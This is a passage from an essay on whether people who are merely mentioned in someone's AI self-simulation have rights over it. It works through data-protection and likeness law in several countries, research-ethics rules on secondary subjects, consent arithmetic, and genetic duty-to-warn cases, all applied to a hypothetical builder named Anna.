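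The bill's official title also mentions people's rights over personal data that such software holds, which would allow a clause on third parties. But Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, judged the bill unlikely to pass without government support. It is a Ten Minute Rule bill, a kind that backbench MPs often use to draw attention to an issue. UK Parliament records from September listed its second reading, the first full debate, for November 13.

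The government had scheduled a consultation on digital replicas for summer 2026, but on October 13 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister asking when it would start. The performers' union Equity (2026) wants the government to go further and introduce personality rights.

In *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI* (2026), the Labour MP Dawn Butler describes another bill, which would require consent before anyone uses AI to generate a person's likeness. People could sue over a breach, some breaches would be crimes, and AI providers would have to act against misuse. Butler sums this up as "my likeness, my consent", which again protects the person imitated. She also wants people to be alerted when AI has created or altered content "involving them". That phrase could cover a sister whom a simulation only talks about, though Butler presents the alerts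 as part of a wider framework and doesn't list them among the bill's provisions.

### Likeness laws in Denmark and France

Onwurah cites Denmark as a model and describes its copyright amendments as giving citizens full ownership of their face, voice and body. The draft the Danish government published in 2025 was narrower. It would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's physical traits with the public without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. It wouldn't cover a text simulation, which copies no physical traits, or a simulation kept within the family, which isn't available to the public. The draft would help the friend with the young child if Anna published a simulation that generated lifelike pictures of the child.

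France makes it a crime to share AI-generated images or speech of someone without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labeled as AI-generated. Anna could therefore avoid the offense by clearly labeling the pictures, so this law doesn't help a friend who doesn't want any pictures of her child in the simulation.

### China and the United States

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 exempts personal and family affairs, much as the GDPR does. But it has no general legal basis like the GDPR's "legitimate interests", so a Chinese company that wants to use messages from third parties will need their consent more often than a European one.

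China also has several rules on imitation. The Civil Code forbids using someone's image without consent, with some exceptions, and gives similar protection to voices. Since 2023, services that edit faces or voices have had to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their separate consent. Draft rules on digital humans from April 2026 would forbid creating one from someone's personal information without consent. The July 2026 rules on human-like AI mainly protect users. The rules on imitation concern the consent of the person whose face, voice or data the digital human reproduces, so they do little for someone who appears only in its stories.

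In the United States, most of the relevant law comes from the states. California lets people make larger businesses delete personal information, but only information that the business collected from them. Anna's sister couldn't use this right against a company that got her messages from Anna. Virginia's law would protect her better because it also covers data that a company obtained about a person from elsewhere. Both laws apply to businesses, so neither would cover Anna herself.

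American likeness law is more developed, partly because celebrities have campaigned for it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives everyone a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, which passes to their heirs. It also creates liability for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The NO FAKES Act, a broader federal bill reintroduced in 2025, would create a right over realistic replicas of a person's voice or appearance. None of these laws would stop a simulation from describing the sister's illness in words.

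### Which third parties each law reaches

The table applies if the builder or a company is a controller under the GDPR. If the household exemption applies and no company is a controller, data protection law gives these people no rights.

| Third party | Data protection law | Likeness law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only mentioned | Yes, if identifiable | No | They may not know about the archive |
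| Correspondent | Yes | Only if the system also imitates them | Their messages are mixed with the builder's |
| Shown in photos or recordings | Yes, if recognizable | Yes, if the system generates their face or voice | Nobody may know who the strangers are |
| Exposed by an inference | Probably, if it concerns an identifiable person | No | A search may find nothing |
| Talks to the simulation | Yes | Only if it learns to imitate them | They may reveal facts about others too |

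People who talk to the simulation have the most legal protection. When a data controller collects their data, it must explain how it will use the data, and the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

Everyone else has to find out that the simulation exists before they can object to it. The GDPR lets people ask a controller whether it holds data about them and request a copy. If Anna's sister asked, the company would have to find the messages about her, including those that don't name her. Since the 2025 Act, a British company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Giving her a copy mustn't harm other people's rights, and the passages about her may include Anna's private thoughts or something their mother told Anna in confidence. So she might receive her own messages and little of what Anna wrote about her.

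## Consent: whose agreement is needed

As long as Anna's simulation stays in the family, data protection law probably doesn't require her to ask anyone's permission. Researchers who collect the same kind of information often have to ask. Researchers in the United States have argued since the late 1990s about whether they also need permission from people whom a participant merely describes.

### The Virginia twin survey

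In the summer of 1998, Virginia Commonwealth University mailed a questionnaire to a girl in a long-term study of twins. Her father opened it and found questions about her parents and her twin. One reportedly asked whether her father had depression, according to van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues (2026), in *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*. He complained to federal regulators that his family was part of research it had not agreed to.

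The regulators found that the university's review board, the committee that approves research on people, hadn't properly considered whether the relatives were research subjects too. The finding meant that a board has to work out who counts as a subject and protect the rights of anyone who does. It didn't mean that everyone mentioned in a survey must consent.

In January 2000, regulators suspended all research on people at Virginia Commonwealth University. Amber's *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* reports that they cited administrative reasons and that the studies resumed by the end of the month. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003) describes a longer disruption that affected more than 1,000 studies and lasted until the final restrictions were lifted in spring 2001. Both accounts can be true if most studies restarted quickly under some restrictions. The university's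 *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001) announced a public debate on the issue and listed relatives, caregivers and colleagues as third parties.

Many researchers thought the father had no claim because his daughter's answers about him would only have been hearsay. Fisher (2006), in *Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research*, endorses the reply that researchers who rely on secondhand reports must show that the reports are accurate, so they can't also dismiss them as too unreliable to hurt anyone. The reply works less well against Anna, because her notes about her father improve the likeness as long as they record what she thinks of him, whether or not it is true. False notes can still hurt him, though.

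### When a described person counts as a subject

The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, covers any living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information. After the Virginia case, two groups of advisers tried to explain what this means for third parties. One worked for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and the other was a federal advisory committee called NHRPAC. Neither group's advice was binding.

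NIH's *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001) counts people as identifiable only if the researcher can readily work out who they are. A full name or a recognizable photo is enough. A word like "father" or "sister" usually isn't, even if someone could find the person by combining the participant's name, address and birthplace, because that takes time and special effort. Language models can now combine such clues automatically, with much less effort, and Anna's relatives already know who her sister is. For simulations, the test should therefore be whether the likely users would recognize someone.

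Private information includes anything a person provides for a specific purpose and reasonably expects to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. NIH generally doesn't count people's jobs, marital status or family structure as private. It also excludes most of what participants say about others to explain their own lives, which it calls contextual information. If researchers need to verify such a claim, they should recruit the person it is about as a subject. If they copy details from someone's private documents in a form that identifies the person, that person also becomes a subject.

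Under this test, what Anna wrote about her childhood with her father is contextual, so he would have no right to refuse. Her sister's messages are closer to a private document because her sister wrote them for one reader. Even the father in Virginia might not have counted as a subject under this test if the questions about him only gave background on his daughter.

NHRPAC's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002) asks boards to consider the amount and sensitivity of the information about a third party, whether it could cause harm, and whether researchers can record it without revealing whom it concerns, as well as whether it is identifiable and private. Boards should also consider how treating the third party as a subject would affect the original participant. For example, if a woman wanted to tell researchers that her father abused her and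 they needed his consent first, he could stop her from describing her own life.

### When researchers can go ahead without consent

Counting as a subject doesn't always give someone a chance to refuse. A board may waive consent when all these conditions hold:

- The research poses no more than minimal risk to the subject.
- Researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver.
- They couldn't practicably do it without identifiable information, if they plan to use any.
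- The waiver won't harm the subject's rights or welfare.
- The researchers will give subjects more information afterwards where appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm is no greater than what people face in daily life or in a routine examination. Fisher gives the example of a study of children's health. Asking about smoking may add little risk, because doctors routinely ask patients about it. Testing children's blood for certain toxic substances may add more, because doctors don't routinely do this and the result could lead to an investigation of the parents.

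Boards apply these conditions inconsistently. Cynthia Dunn, a consultant quoted in *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration*, said the same board could decide the same issue differently on different days. The University of Minnesota used to treat waivers for third parties as implied, but began to record them formally after the Virginia case.

People who don't count as subjects can still get some protection. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from another federal advisory committee, recommends that boards consider greater-than-minimal risks to these people. Boards would consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly the research would cause it. The committee's examples include bystanders recorded by wearable devices and relatives whose private information is exposed by genetic research.

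The Common Rule doesn't apply to Anna because she isn't doing research. If it did, she could probably get a waiver of consent for the buyer of her bicycle. She couldn't get one for her sister's diagnosis, because the risk is more than minimal and she could easily call her sister and ask.

### Consent for an inferred genome

Geneticists have recently had to decide whether a person must consent to having their DNA inferred. Some family studies lack DNA from one parent, so researchers estimate it from the DNA of the children and the other parent. They use the estimate to separate the effects of inherited genes from the effects of parenting.

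Van de Weijer and colleagues argue that estimating a missing parent's genome from relatives' DNA requires that parent's consent, because it is obvious whose genome it is. If both parents are missing and the software can only estimate their combined DNA, the result doesn't match any real person, so they consider it neither identifiable nor personal. They discuss two arguments for relying on the child's consent alone. One is that the half of the parent's DNA that researchers can be sure of came from a child who agreed to take part. The other is that the estimate resembles the family history that patients already give to doctors. They reply that most people who donate DNA don't know that researchers can use it this way, so their consent hardly covers it.

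Their advice also depends on why consent may be missing. If the parent refused or withdrew, researchers shouldn't estimate the genome. If the parent never answered, a review board should judge whether the relatives' consent is enough, and be stricter when the topic is contentious. If nobody contacted the parent, researchers should contact them first. When the records don't show what happened, the safest course is to assume the parent refused. Researchers shouldn't skip these steps just to save time or money.

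The same distinctions make sense for simulations. If Anna's sister refuses, Anna should delete her sister's messages and shouldn't use a model to reconstruct them from Anna's replies. An old friend who never answers hasn't refused, so Anna might reasonably keep his holiday plans but leave out his divorce.

In Iceland, the company deCODE genetics estimated the DNA of volunteers' close relatives, who hadn't agreed to take part. The country's data protection authority refused to let the company link these estimates to hospital records without consent, but later allowed it to generate the estimates during an analysis as long as it didn't store them. This arrangement would do little to protect Anna's sister, because a simulation can infer her illness during a conversation and tell a cousin without ever saving the inference.

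### Generational consent

Companies that sell ancestry tests or host family trees have the same problem as companies that host simulations, because each customer provides information about many other people. In *Family tree and ancestry inference*, Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015) examined the terms, privacy policies and consent forms of 21 such companies to see what the companies told customers about relatives.

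Most of the companies that built family trees from names and records told customers to get permission from living relatives. Genes Reunited made customers promise that they had permission from every living person mentioned, and provide proof if asked. None of the seven companies that relied mainly on a DNA sample discussed the ethical implications for third parties. Companies were thus more careful about an aunt's birthday than about DNA that could reveal her risk of disease. (Two of the three companies that combined family histories with DNA, 23andMe and AncestryDNA, did ask customers to get permission before giving information about others.)

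Even the better warnings were often deep in long documents that few customers are likely to read. Wallace and colleagues recommend that companies clearly explain how a test could affect relatives, and that the company will receive relatives' data and may link it to other databases. They also suggest asking customers to tell their relatives before taking part, and perhaps to tick a line on the consent form.

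Wallace and colleagues suggest that this could develop into "generational consent", in which a decision about genetic testing involves the wider family. The model comes from genetic counseling and family studies, where the professional starts with one person and reaches the others through that person. Wallace and colleagues leave the details open, and the customer would still decide whom to tell. The companies they studied had a contract only with the customer and often couldn't know who the relatives were, so the companies naturally treated the customer as the only decision-maker.

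This means a relative could object and the customer could still take the test. Generational consent might therefore lead to more family conversations while leaving the decision to the customer alone. Simulation companies could do more, because an archive often includes the addresses and phone numbers of the people in it. A company could contact the sister and refuse to process her messages until she herself replied.

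### Whose consent simulation projects seek

Most ethical proposals about simulations concentrate on the person being copied. One philosophical test, the minimally viable permissibility principle, permits creating and using a digital duplicate if five conditions hold. The person copied must have given informed consent and be able to withdraw it. The duplicate must have at least some value. People who interact with it must know what it is. Someone must have taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks. Finally, the situation must not call for the real person, as an evening talk with a spouse would.

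The conditions are meant to be sufficient together, so a duplicate that fails one isn't automatically wrong. The consent condition requires that people know who is copying them and why, and that they can try the duplicate before others use it. Most simulations of an ex or a boss would fail it, even those made for private amusement. But the condition gives no say to anyone else who appears in the source material. The third parties the principle mentions are people who talk to the duplicate.

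Anna's simulation could meet four of the conditions without Anna speaking to her sister. The sister's only protection is the condition about reducing risks, and it protects her only if Anna considers her at risk. The principle's main example is a duplicate of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, made with his consent. It imitated his philosophical writing, which contains far less private information about family than a decade of private messages.

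*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader framework, developed at an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025. An earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), has the same main elements. The framework has two tiers based on harm and proportionality, and draws on four values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value matters depends on the setting, such as medicine or entertainment. The paper lists privacy loss as a risk, but its summary doesn't specify whose privacy. "Information permission" could naturally extend to the sister, who supplied some of the information, and "appropriate access" could limit who hears about her illness. Neither value settles whether Anna needs the sister's consent.

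*"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its discussion of *Star Trek* episodes in which characters build interactive copies of their colleagues. It defends a right to refuse to be simulated, based on a person's authority over themselves, so nobody would have to prove harm. The right would help Anna's sister only if the simulation could play her as well as talk about her, which Anna could probably arrange with a prompt and the sister's half of their chat.

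Academic projects have mostly asked only the participants for consent. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults using two-hour AI-led interviews and survey answers. Each participant gave consent, made an avatar, did the interview, completed surveys and experiments, and later repeated some of them. None of these steps involved the people participants talked about, though it would be hard to talk about your life for two hours without mentioning family. NIH's advisers would probably have called these mentions contextual information. That view is reasonable while researchers keep the transcripts confidential, but less so if strangers can question the simulations.

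*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) studied an AI agent called Liv in a group chat, using a collection of 16,000 messages. The researchers decided that being in a chat with an AI doesn't mean agreeing to let them analyze your messages. Before submitting the paper, they contacted the members whose messages they had used and asked separately about messages from after Liv joined, older messages and specific quotations. They used a special procedure for the most sensitive excerpts, including a mother's reaction to Liv's response to a photo of her baby. They also kept the full collection private because they thought no reasonable anonymization would make it safe to publish.

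### Why Anna can't ask for everyone's consent

Asking the members of one chat is manageable, but if Anna needed agreement from everyone in her archive, she would almost certainly fail. If each of n people agrees independently with probability q, the chance that all of them agree is qⁿ.

| People asked | Each agrees with 95% probability | Each agrees with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
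| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | About 2 in 10 million | 5% |

For an even chance that all 300 people agree, each would need about a 99.8 percent chance of agreeing. Friends may influence each other, which makes unanimity more likely, but not enough to make it probable. Suppose the idea is equally likely to be popular among Anna's friends, with each having a 99 percent chance of agreeing, or less popular, with each having a 91 percent chance. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance that everyone agrees is only about 2.5 percent.

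Even 95 percent is optimistic, because many people never answer. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited 9.2 million people and recruited about 500,000 (5.5 percent). It asked strangers for much more than Anna would ask of her friends, so her response rate should be far higher. But she couldn't reach some of the people in her archive.

Anna could instead ask each person only about their own material and leave out those who refuse. If each person has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, about 285 of the 300 would agree, and she could still build the simulation. Shared material would still be a problem. In a group chat with ten other people, the chance that all ten would agree is about 60 percent, and removing one person's messages could make the others' replies meaningless. Anna would also have to contact hundreds of people about messages that hardly matter to them.

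### A narrower rule

A more practical rule would require consent only where the material could do real harm or the simulation relies heavily on one person. NHRPAC's factors of sensitivity and quantity are a good starting point. Anna would need consent from anyone the likely users could recognize if that person wrote a large share of the messages, or if the material includes something sensitive that they confided to her or that shows them in a private setting.

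Asking for consent only from people who wrote at least a set share of the messages keeps the number of requests manageable. In the archive of 434,085 messages that Wellyanto and colleagues used, other people wrote about 61 percent. At most 61 of them can each have written at least 1 percent of the archive, and at most 12 can each have written at least 5 percent. The actual numbers would be much lower, because a few close friends and relatives usually write most of the messages. But a percentage can be too lenient for a large archive. One percent of this one is more than 4,000 messages, which may be plenty to imitate someone, so a fixed limit, such as 1,000 messages, may work better.

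The diagnosis alone is enough reason for Anna to need her sister's agreement. Anna should ask her separately about each use, since she may be happy for their mother, but not their cousins, to hear about her treatment. If she refuses, Anna can remove the diagnosis and the clues to it and keep the rest of the simulation.

The friend's child qualifies because of the photos, and the parents would have to decide. The parents' consent shouldn't last forever. Fisher recommends that researchers running long studies ask children again as they mature and get new consent when they reach adulthood. People who run a simulation for decades could do the same.

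Anna's simulation doesn't need her father's consent, because he hasn't written to her in years and the claims about him come from her own experience. Requiring his consent would let him decide whether the simulation could talk about her childhood. Without that requirement, however, he has no say over accusations he disputes, which is a serious problem if they are false. He needs some other protection, such as a chance to add his own account. The buyer of the bicycle doesn't need to consent either, and would have little reason to care.

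The rule works worst for people whose private information can be inferred from facts about someone else. If the illness is inherited, Anna can't ask her sister's children for consent without telling them about it. Some ethicists regard genetic information as belonging to the whole family, and would say the children are entitled to know anyway. If the children aren't told, Anna can only ask her sister and hide the diagnosis from users who don't already know about it.

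Anna also has to find the sensitive material. A model could help, but the models tested in *IDP-Bench* often failed to name everyone a disclosure affected. And people disagree about what is sensitive. Anna may see nothing private in a joke about a friend's drinking, while the friend may be trying to hide a relapse.

### Predicting what people would agree to

A builder might try to avoid all these requests for consent by having a model guess who would say yes. The team that simulated Igor Kiriluk similarly assumed that he would have approved. Anna has ten years of messages from her friends, and she could ask a model to use them to guess whether each friend would agree.

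*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well models predict people's privacy choices. It used answers from 1,000 people in five earlier studies on topics such as sharing data with chatbots and giving permissions to AI agents. Nine models received different combinations of each person's demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, then predicted 7 to 10 of that person's answers.

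The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4 percent of the answers correctly when given people's experience and attitudes, only slightly better than the 36.3 percent it predicted with no information about them. Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone, because people who say they worry about privacy may still share a lot. The models did worst with people who used AI heavily and had few privacy concerns, and may have overestimated how much they would share.

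These scores probably underestimate how well a model could predict consent. Most questions had four or five answers, and only an exact match counted, so a model that chose "often" instead of "usually" got no credit. Anna would only need a yes or a no. Her archive also contains much more about her friends than a short questionnaire does. However, the studies asked people about sharing their own data with AI systems, and people may feel quite differently about appearing in a friend's simulation. Newer models alone may not help much, since larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference in the test.

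A high accuracy figure could also be misleading. If 285 of Anna's 300 contacts would agree, a model that always predicts "yes" is right 95 percent of the time but misses all 15 people who would refuse. A better model might correctly classify 80 percent of each group. It would identify 12 of the 15 but also wrongly flag 57 people who would agree. If Anna asked only the 69 people it flagged, the three it missed would be included in the simulation against their wishes.

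Predictions could still help Anna decide whom to ask about material that the narrower rule doesn't cover, but they shouldn't replace her sister's answer about the diagnosis. To make the prediction, the model would have to analyze the messages that her sister might not want it to see. Even a correct guess could leave her sister feeling ignored. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* reports a similar concern about the Virginia case from Marianne Elliott, a research administrator who had worked for the federal office that oversees research on people. She thought the father was probably angrier about not being asked than about anything else.

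## Notice: telling people that they are affected

The narrower consent rule leaves out Anna's father and most of her 300 correspondents, who may still want to know that a simulation can talk about them. Genetics clinics have decades of experience giving people news they never asked for, and researchers have measured which methods work. But news of a genetic risk serves a different purpose, because it may help a relative avoid an illness, while someone told about a simulation can mainly object to it.

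### How relatives learn of a genetic risk

The patient usually tells the relatives who may be at risk. The clinic explains who they are and gives the patient a "family letter" to pass on. If a relative then tests positive, the clinic repeats the process with that person's relatives, a practice doctors call cascade testing.

Warnings passed on through patients often don't reach their relatives. *Privacy Implications of Contacting the At-Risk Relatives of Patients* (Tiller, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than half of at-risk relatives take up testing, and cites an Australian study in which relatives hadn't heard about the risk in more than half of the families. Patients who are ill themselves find it a burden to tell relatives. *In the family* (Lucassen and Clarke, 2021) mentions other reasons for not telling them, such as distance, old quarrels, reluctance to bring bad news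 and uncertainty about when to raise it.

With the patient's consent, the clinic can write to relatives directly. Tiller and colleagues cite a review of 87 studies in which direct contact raised uptake of testing from 40 to 62 percent. Some relatives who weren't tested may have read the letter and decided against it, so uptake understates how many people the letters reach. In a South Australian study, direct contact almost doubled testing, and nobody complained about privacy. The service there wrote to relatives routinely until 2019, then cut back for lack of resources.

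In serious cases, a clinic may tell a relative about a genetic risk even though the patient objects. Under British professional guidance, quoted in *Professional duties are now considered legal duties of care within genomic medicine* (Middleton, Patch and colleagues, 2020), clinicians should first seek the patient's consent. If they can't get it, they should discuss the case with experienced colleagues, tell the patient what they intend to do and why, give the relative only the information needed to explain the risk, and record their reasons.

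Lucassen and Clarke give the example of John, who has an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer and has had little contact with his younger brother for ten years. Screening could save the brother's life, so Lucassen and Clarke would both try to find him.

### The joint account model

In 2004 the ethicist Michael Parker and the clinical geneticist Anneke Lucassen compared genetic information to a joint bank account. Under ordinary medical confidentiality, a test result is private to the patient, and a clinician needs a special reason to share it. In the joint account model, the clinic instead shares the information with any relative who could benefit from it, unless there is a good reason not to.

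Their argument is partly about fairness. A doctor interprets a patient's test using the family's medical history, which the patient often supplies without asking the relatives. Patients who have benefited from their relatives' information shouldn't then be able to stop those relatives from benefiting from the result.

The model applies only to the part of a medical record that relatives may have in common. *Approaching confidentiality at a familial level in genomic medicine* (Dheensa, Fenwick and Lucassen, 2017) gives the example of a man who has prostate cancer and a variant in BRCA2, a gene linked to several cancers. His sister later visits the clinic, knowing only that breast cancer runs in the family. The clinician can tell her that a BRCA2 variant partly explains the family's history, and offer her a test, without mentioning her brother or his illness.

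Critics doubt that genetic information belongs to a family in this way. Angus Clarke, Lucassen's co-author, thinks a person's genetic status is mostly personal and theirs to share. The philosopher Matthew Liao points out that some variants arise spontaneously and some carriers never fall ill. The risk to relatives may therefore be lower than it first appears, and he thinks only a few cases justify overriding confidentiality, according to Mitchell, Ploem and colleagues (2017) in *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law*. It is also unclear which relatives a genetic family includes.

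Leaving out the patient's name may not protect the patient either. Clarke thinks John's brother would often guess that John was ill and had chosen not to tell him. Lucassen accepts that relatives may guess, but says that people make such guesses all the time and that the clinician hasn't broken a confidence. *Using a genetic test result in the care of family members* argues that a variant shared by several relatives needn't identify any of them, but concedes that it might in a very small family in conflict. Anna's family comes close to that description.

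Despite their differences, Lucassen and Clarke agree that a patient shouldn't be able to stop a laboratory from using a result to test relatives. The joint account model allows more sharing within a family and gives nobody a veto. If Anna's relatives applied it to her sister's diagnosis, the sister would have less power to keep the diagnosis from them than she has now. But the model would at most support telling them that an illness runs in the family. It wouldn't justify a simulation that describes her treatment, because that concerns only her.

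### What patients and clinicians think of sharing

Dheensa, Fenwick and Lucassen (2016) interviewed 33 people in England for *Is this knowledge mine and nobody else's?* Most had tested positive for an inherited condition such as a cancer syndrome. Almost all saw the genetic finding as family information, though some saw the way the illness affected them as personal. They said they would feel the same about relatives they no longer spoke to. Most found it acceptable for a clinician to tell relatives without the patient's explicit consent, and nobody thought a clinician should respect a refusal just because the information was private.

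They still wanted to know in advance how clinicians would share it. Some wanted patients to be able to agree or disagree, but then said clinicians should overrule anyone who disagreed. They didn't want a clinic to ask permission each time it found another relative, because this would delay care.

The interviews probably overstate support for sharing. The researchers asked clinics to invite patients who had kept a result from their family, but none took part. In two earlier surveys, most respondents opposed telling even immediate relatives without written consent.

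Clinicians were much more hesitant. For the 2017 study, Dheensa and colleagues held 16 focus groups with 80 health professionals, including 37 genetic counselors, from 14 of the UK's 24 genetics services. Official guidance had favored the family approach since 2011, but most participants still treated results as private to the patient. They said patients rarely refused to share, yet described around 30 cases in which a relative hadn't been told. None reported writing to relatives or to relatives' doctors, and some were reluctant even when a patient had asked them to.

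The researchers grouped the participants' reasons under seven headings. Participants doubted that they could separate family information from personal information, and feared that a letter would worsen a quarrel or damage trust in the health service. They hoped that relatives would find out some other way, and preferred to encourage patients to tell them at follow-up appointments, though these were becoming rarer. They also lacked time and staff, worried about lawsuits, and didn't want to act before other clinics did.

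They hoped the news would get around, but it sometimes didn't. In about 2002, one participant told a woman that her son could have a test. He came in 12 years later and had the variant.

The wider medical profession seems equally divided. *Recent developments in genetic/genomic medicine* cites a poll by the BMJ, a British medical journal, in which 51 percent said it is sometimes acceptable to share a patient's genetic information with relatives without consent, and 49 percent said it never is.

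### Court cases on the duty to warn

In 1987, doctors in Florida treated Marianne New for an inherited thyroid cancer. Three years later her adult daughter, Heidi Pate, learned that she had the same disease, at an advanced stage. She sued, saying that if she had been tested earlier, the disease would probably have been curable. In *Pate v. Threlkel* (1995), Justice Wells wrote for the Florida Supreme Court that a doctor's duty to warn can exist for the benefit of a patient's children, but that the doctor fulfills it by warning the patient. He reasoned that patients can ordinarily be expected to pass on a warning, and that tracing relatives would burden doctors too heavily. Later evidence on family communication suggests that patients pass on warnings less reliably than he expected.

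A New Jersey appeals court went further a year later. Donna Safer was ten when her father died of colon cancer in 1964, and she developed the disease at 36. Her mother testified that the surgeon had said he was treating a blockage or an infection, and that he told her not to worry when she asked whether it could affect the children. In *Safer v. Estate of Pack* (1996), Judge Kestin held that a doctor must take reasonable steps to make sure the information reaches those at risk, and declined to say that telling the patient is always enough. He left open what a doctor should do if the patient forbids disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues note that New Jersey's Genetic Privacy Act has since limited the ruling's effect by banning disclosure of identifiable genetic information without consent.

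The main English case is *ABC v St George's*. A man killed his wife in 2007, and the psychiatric team treating him came to suspect Huntington's disease. His daughter, known as ABC, became pregnant in 2009. He refused to let the team tell her, and by the time doctors confirmed the diagnosis, her pregnancy was past 24 weeks, the usual legal limit for an abortion. One of his doctors accidentally told her in 2010, and she later tested positive. She sued, saying she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known.

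In *ABC v St George's Healthcare Trust and Ors*, Mcmillan (2020) explains that the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Yip, found that one of the health trusts, which had also provided the family with therapy, owed the daughter a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality and the public interest in medical confidentiality generally. The daughter still lost, because the judge accepted that reasonable doctors could have decided either way and wasn't convinced that the daughter would have had an abortion.

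Mcmillan describes the result as a "duty to consider". It arises only where clinicians have a close connection to the relative, and it doesn't require them to trace unknown cousins. But Middleton and colleagues stress that if clinicians conclude a relative should know, the law requires them to tell that person.

### Australia's guidance on contact details

A clinic needs contact details to write to a patient's relatives about their genetic risk, and many Australian clinicians feared that collecting these from the patient would breach the relatives' privacy. Tiller and Otlowski (2025), in *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk*, describe how the country's privacy regulator settled the question in May 2025. With the patient's consent, clinics may collect and use the details if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reduce a serious threat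 to the relative's life, health or safety. The regulator pointed out that a clinic can hardly ask a relative for permission before it has their contact details.

The guidance allows clinics to make contact but doesn't require it. It interprets federal law, which covers private clinics. Public hospitals follow state and territory rules, though Tiller and Otlowski think those rules allow the same practice.

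The earlier legal analysis by Tiller and colleagues compared two letters a clinic might send. One tells the recipient only that a relative has a DNA change that raises the risk of an inherited condition. The other also names the gene, so it is more likely to count as sensitive information about the recipient. Both must explain who collected the recipient's details, why, and how she can complain. The clinic may send a follow-up letter, but it can't add her to a mailing list without her consent, and it should stop contacting her if she asks.

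### The right not to know

Some people would rather not learn that they may develop a serious illness. They can't easily say so in advance, because asking them whether they want to know reveals that there is something to know. The legal scholar Graeme Laurie therefore treats the wish not to know as a matter of privacy. In his view, a clinician should consider how a relative might react to the news, and tell them only if the medical benefit justifies the intrusion.

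Tiller and Otlowski reply that Australian privacy law contains no right not to know, and that a letter from the patient intrudes just as much as one from the clinic. They cite a 2003 Australian inquiry that assumed few people would choose ignorance if they could reduce a serious risk. This argument is much weaker for Huntington's disease, which no established treatment prevents. A vague first letter is a partial solution, since the recipient can decide not to ask for more, but it still leaves her worried.

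The right matters less for most people in a simulation, because they don't learn about a future illness when they learn about the simulation. Anna's nieces and nephews are an exception, since they would learn from a notice, as from a request for consent, that they might have inherited an illness.

### Why notice of a simulation works differently

Unlike a clinic's letter, Anna's message is unlikely to save a life, so its value depends on whether recipients can object, ask what the archive contains or add their own account. If they can't, telling them about the simulation may only worry them.

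A warning about an inherited cancer can remain useful for decades, until the disease develops. But notice of a simulation loses much of its value once relatives start using the simulation, because Anna can't make a cousin forget what he has heard. If she fine-tunes a model, she would also have to retrain it to remove someone. She should therefore tell people before adding their material to the index or the training data.

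Anna also has a stronger motive to stay silent than most patients. A patient who warns her brother may lose some privacy, but Anna may lose part of her simulation if her sister or father objects. Many patients fail to pass on a warning even without that motive, so builders would probably tell relatives even less often if the decision were left to them.

A hosting company could reduce this problem by waiting for the sister's own reply before processing her messages. She could reply through a link that Anna forwards, so Anna wouldn't have to give the company the sister's phone number. Direct contact from the company would probably work less well than a letter from a clinic. People have reason to trust a genetics service, but an unexpected message from an unknown AI company about their private chats looks like a scam.

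If Anna runs the simulation at home, nobody can check whether she has told anyone, and data protection law probably doesn't require her to.

### Telling Anna's sister

Anna needs her sister's consent to use the diagnosis, so notice is only the start of their conversation. Anna should make contact herself, before any of the sister's messages go into the simulation. The first message should leave out the illness, because someone else might read it on her sister's phone. It could be as short as this:

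> "I'm making an AI version of myself from my old notes and messages, so the family can talk to it. I haven't put in anything you wrote. Can we talk before I decide what to include?"

When they talk, Anna should tell her sister that the archive contains the messages about her diagnosis and other clues to it, such as the canceled holiday. Her sister also needs to know who will be able to use the simulation, which companies will process the messages, whether the simulation saves conversations, and that it may infer or invent things. Anna should say that she will leave out everything about the illness if her sister says no or doesn't answer.

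Anna shouldn't write to her sister's children. If the illness is inherited and treatable, there is a strong case for telling them, but a genetics clinic can do that with the sister's consent and offer them counseling and a test. A simulation that accidentally revealed the illness would repeat what happened to ABC. Middleton and colleagues note that the judge strongly criticized the doctor who inadvertently told her, because such news calls for sensitivity and follow-up.

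### Telling her father

Anna's father doesn't get to decide whether she can describe her childhood, but he can't correct a false claim if he doesn't know the simulation exists. Anna could ask a relative who is still in touch with him to pass on a letter, much as a clinic may contact a patient's relative through that relative's family doctor. The letter should reach him before other relatives start using the simulation.

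The letter could say that Anna is building a simulation of herself for the family, that it will talk about her early life and mention him, and that he may send his own account or ask about particular facts. The letter shouldn't repeat the accusations, because someone else in his household might open it, and he may prefer not to read what his daughter wrote about him.

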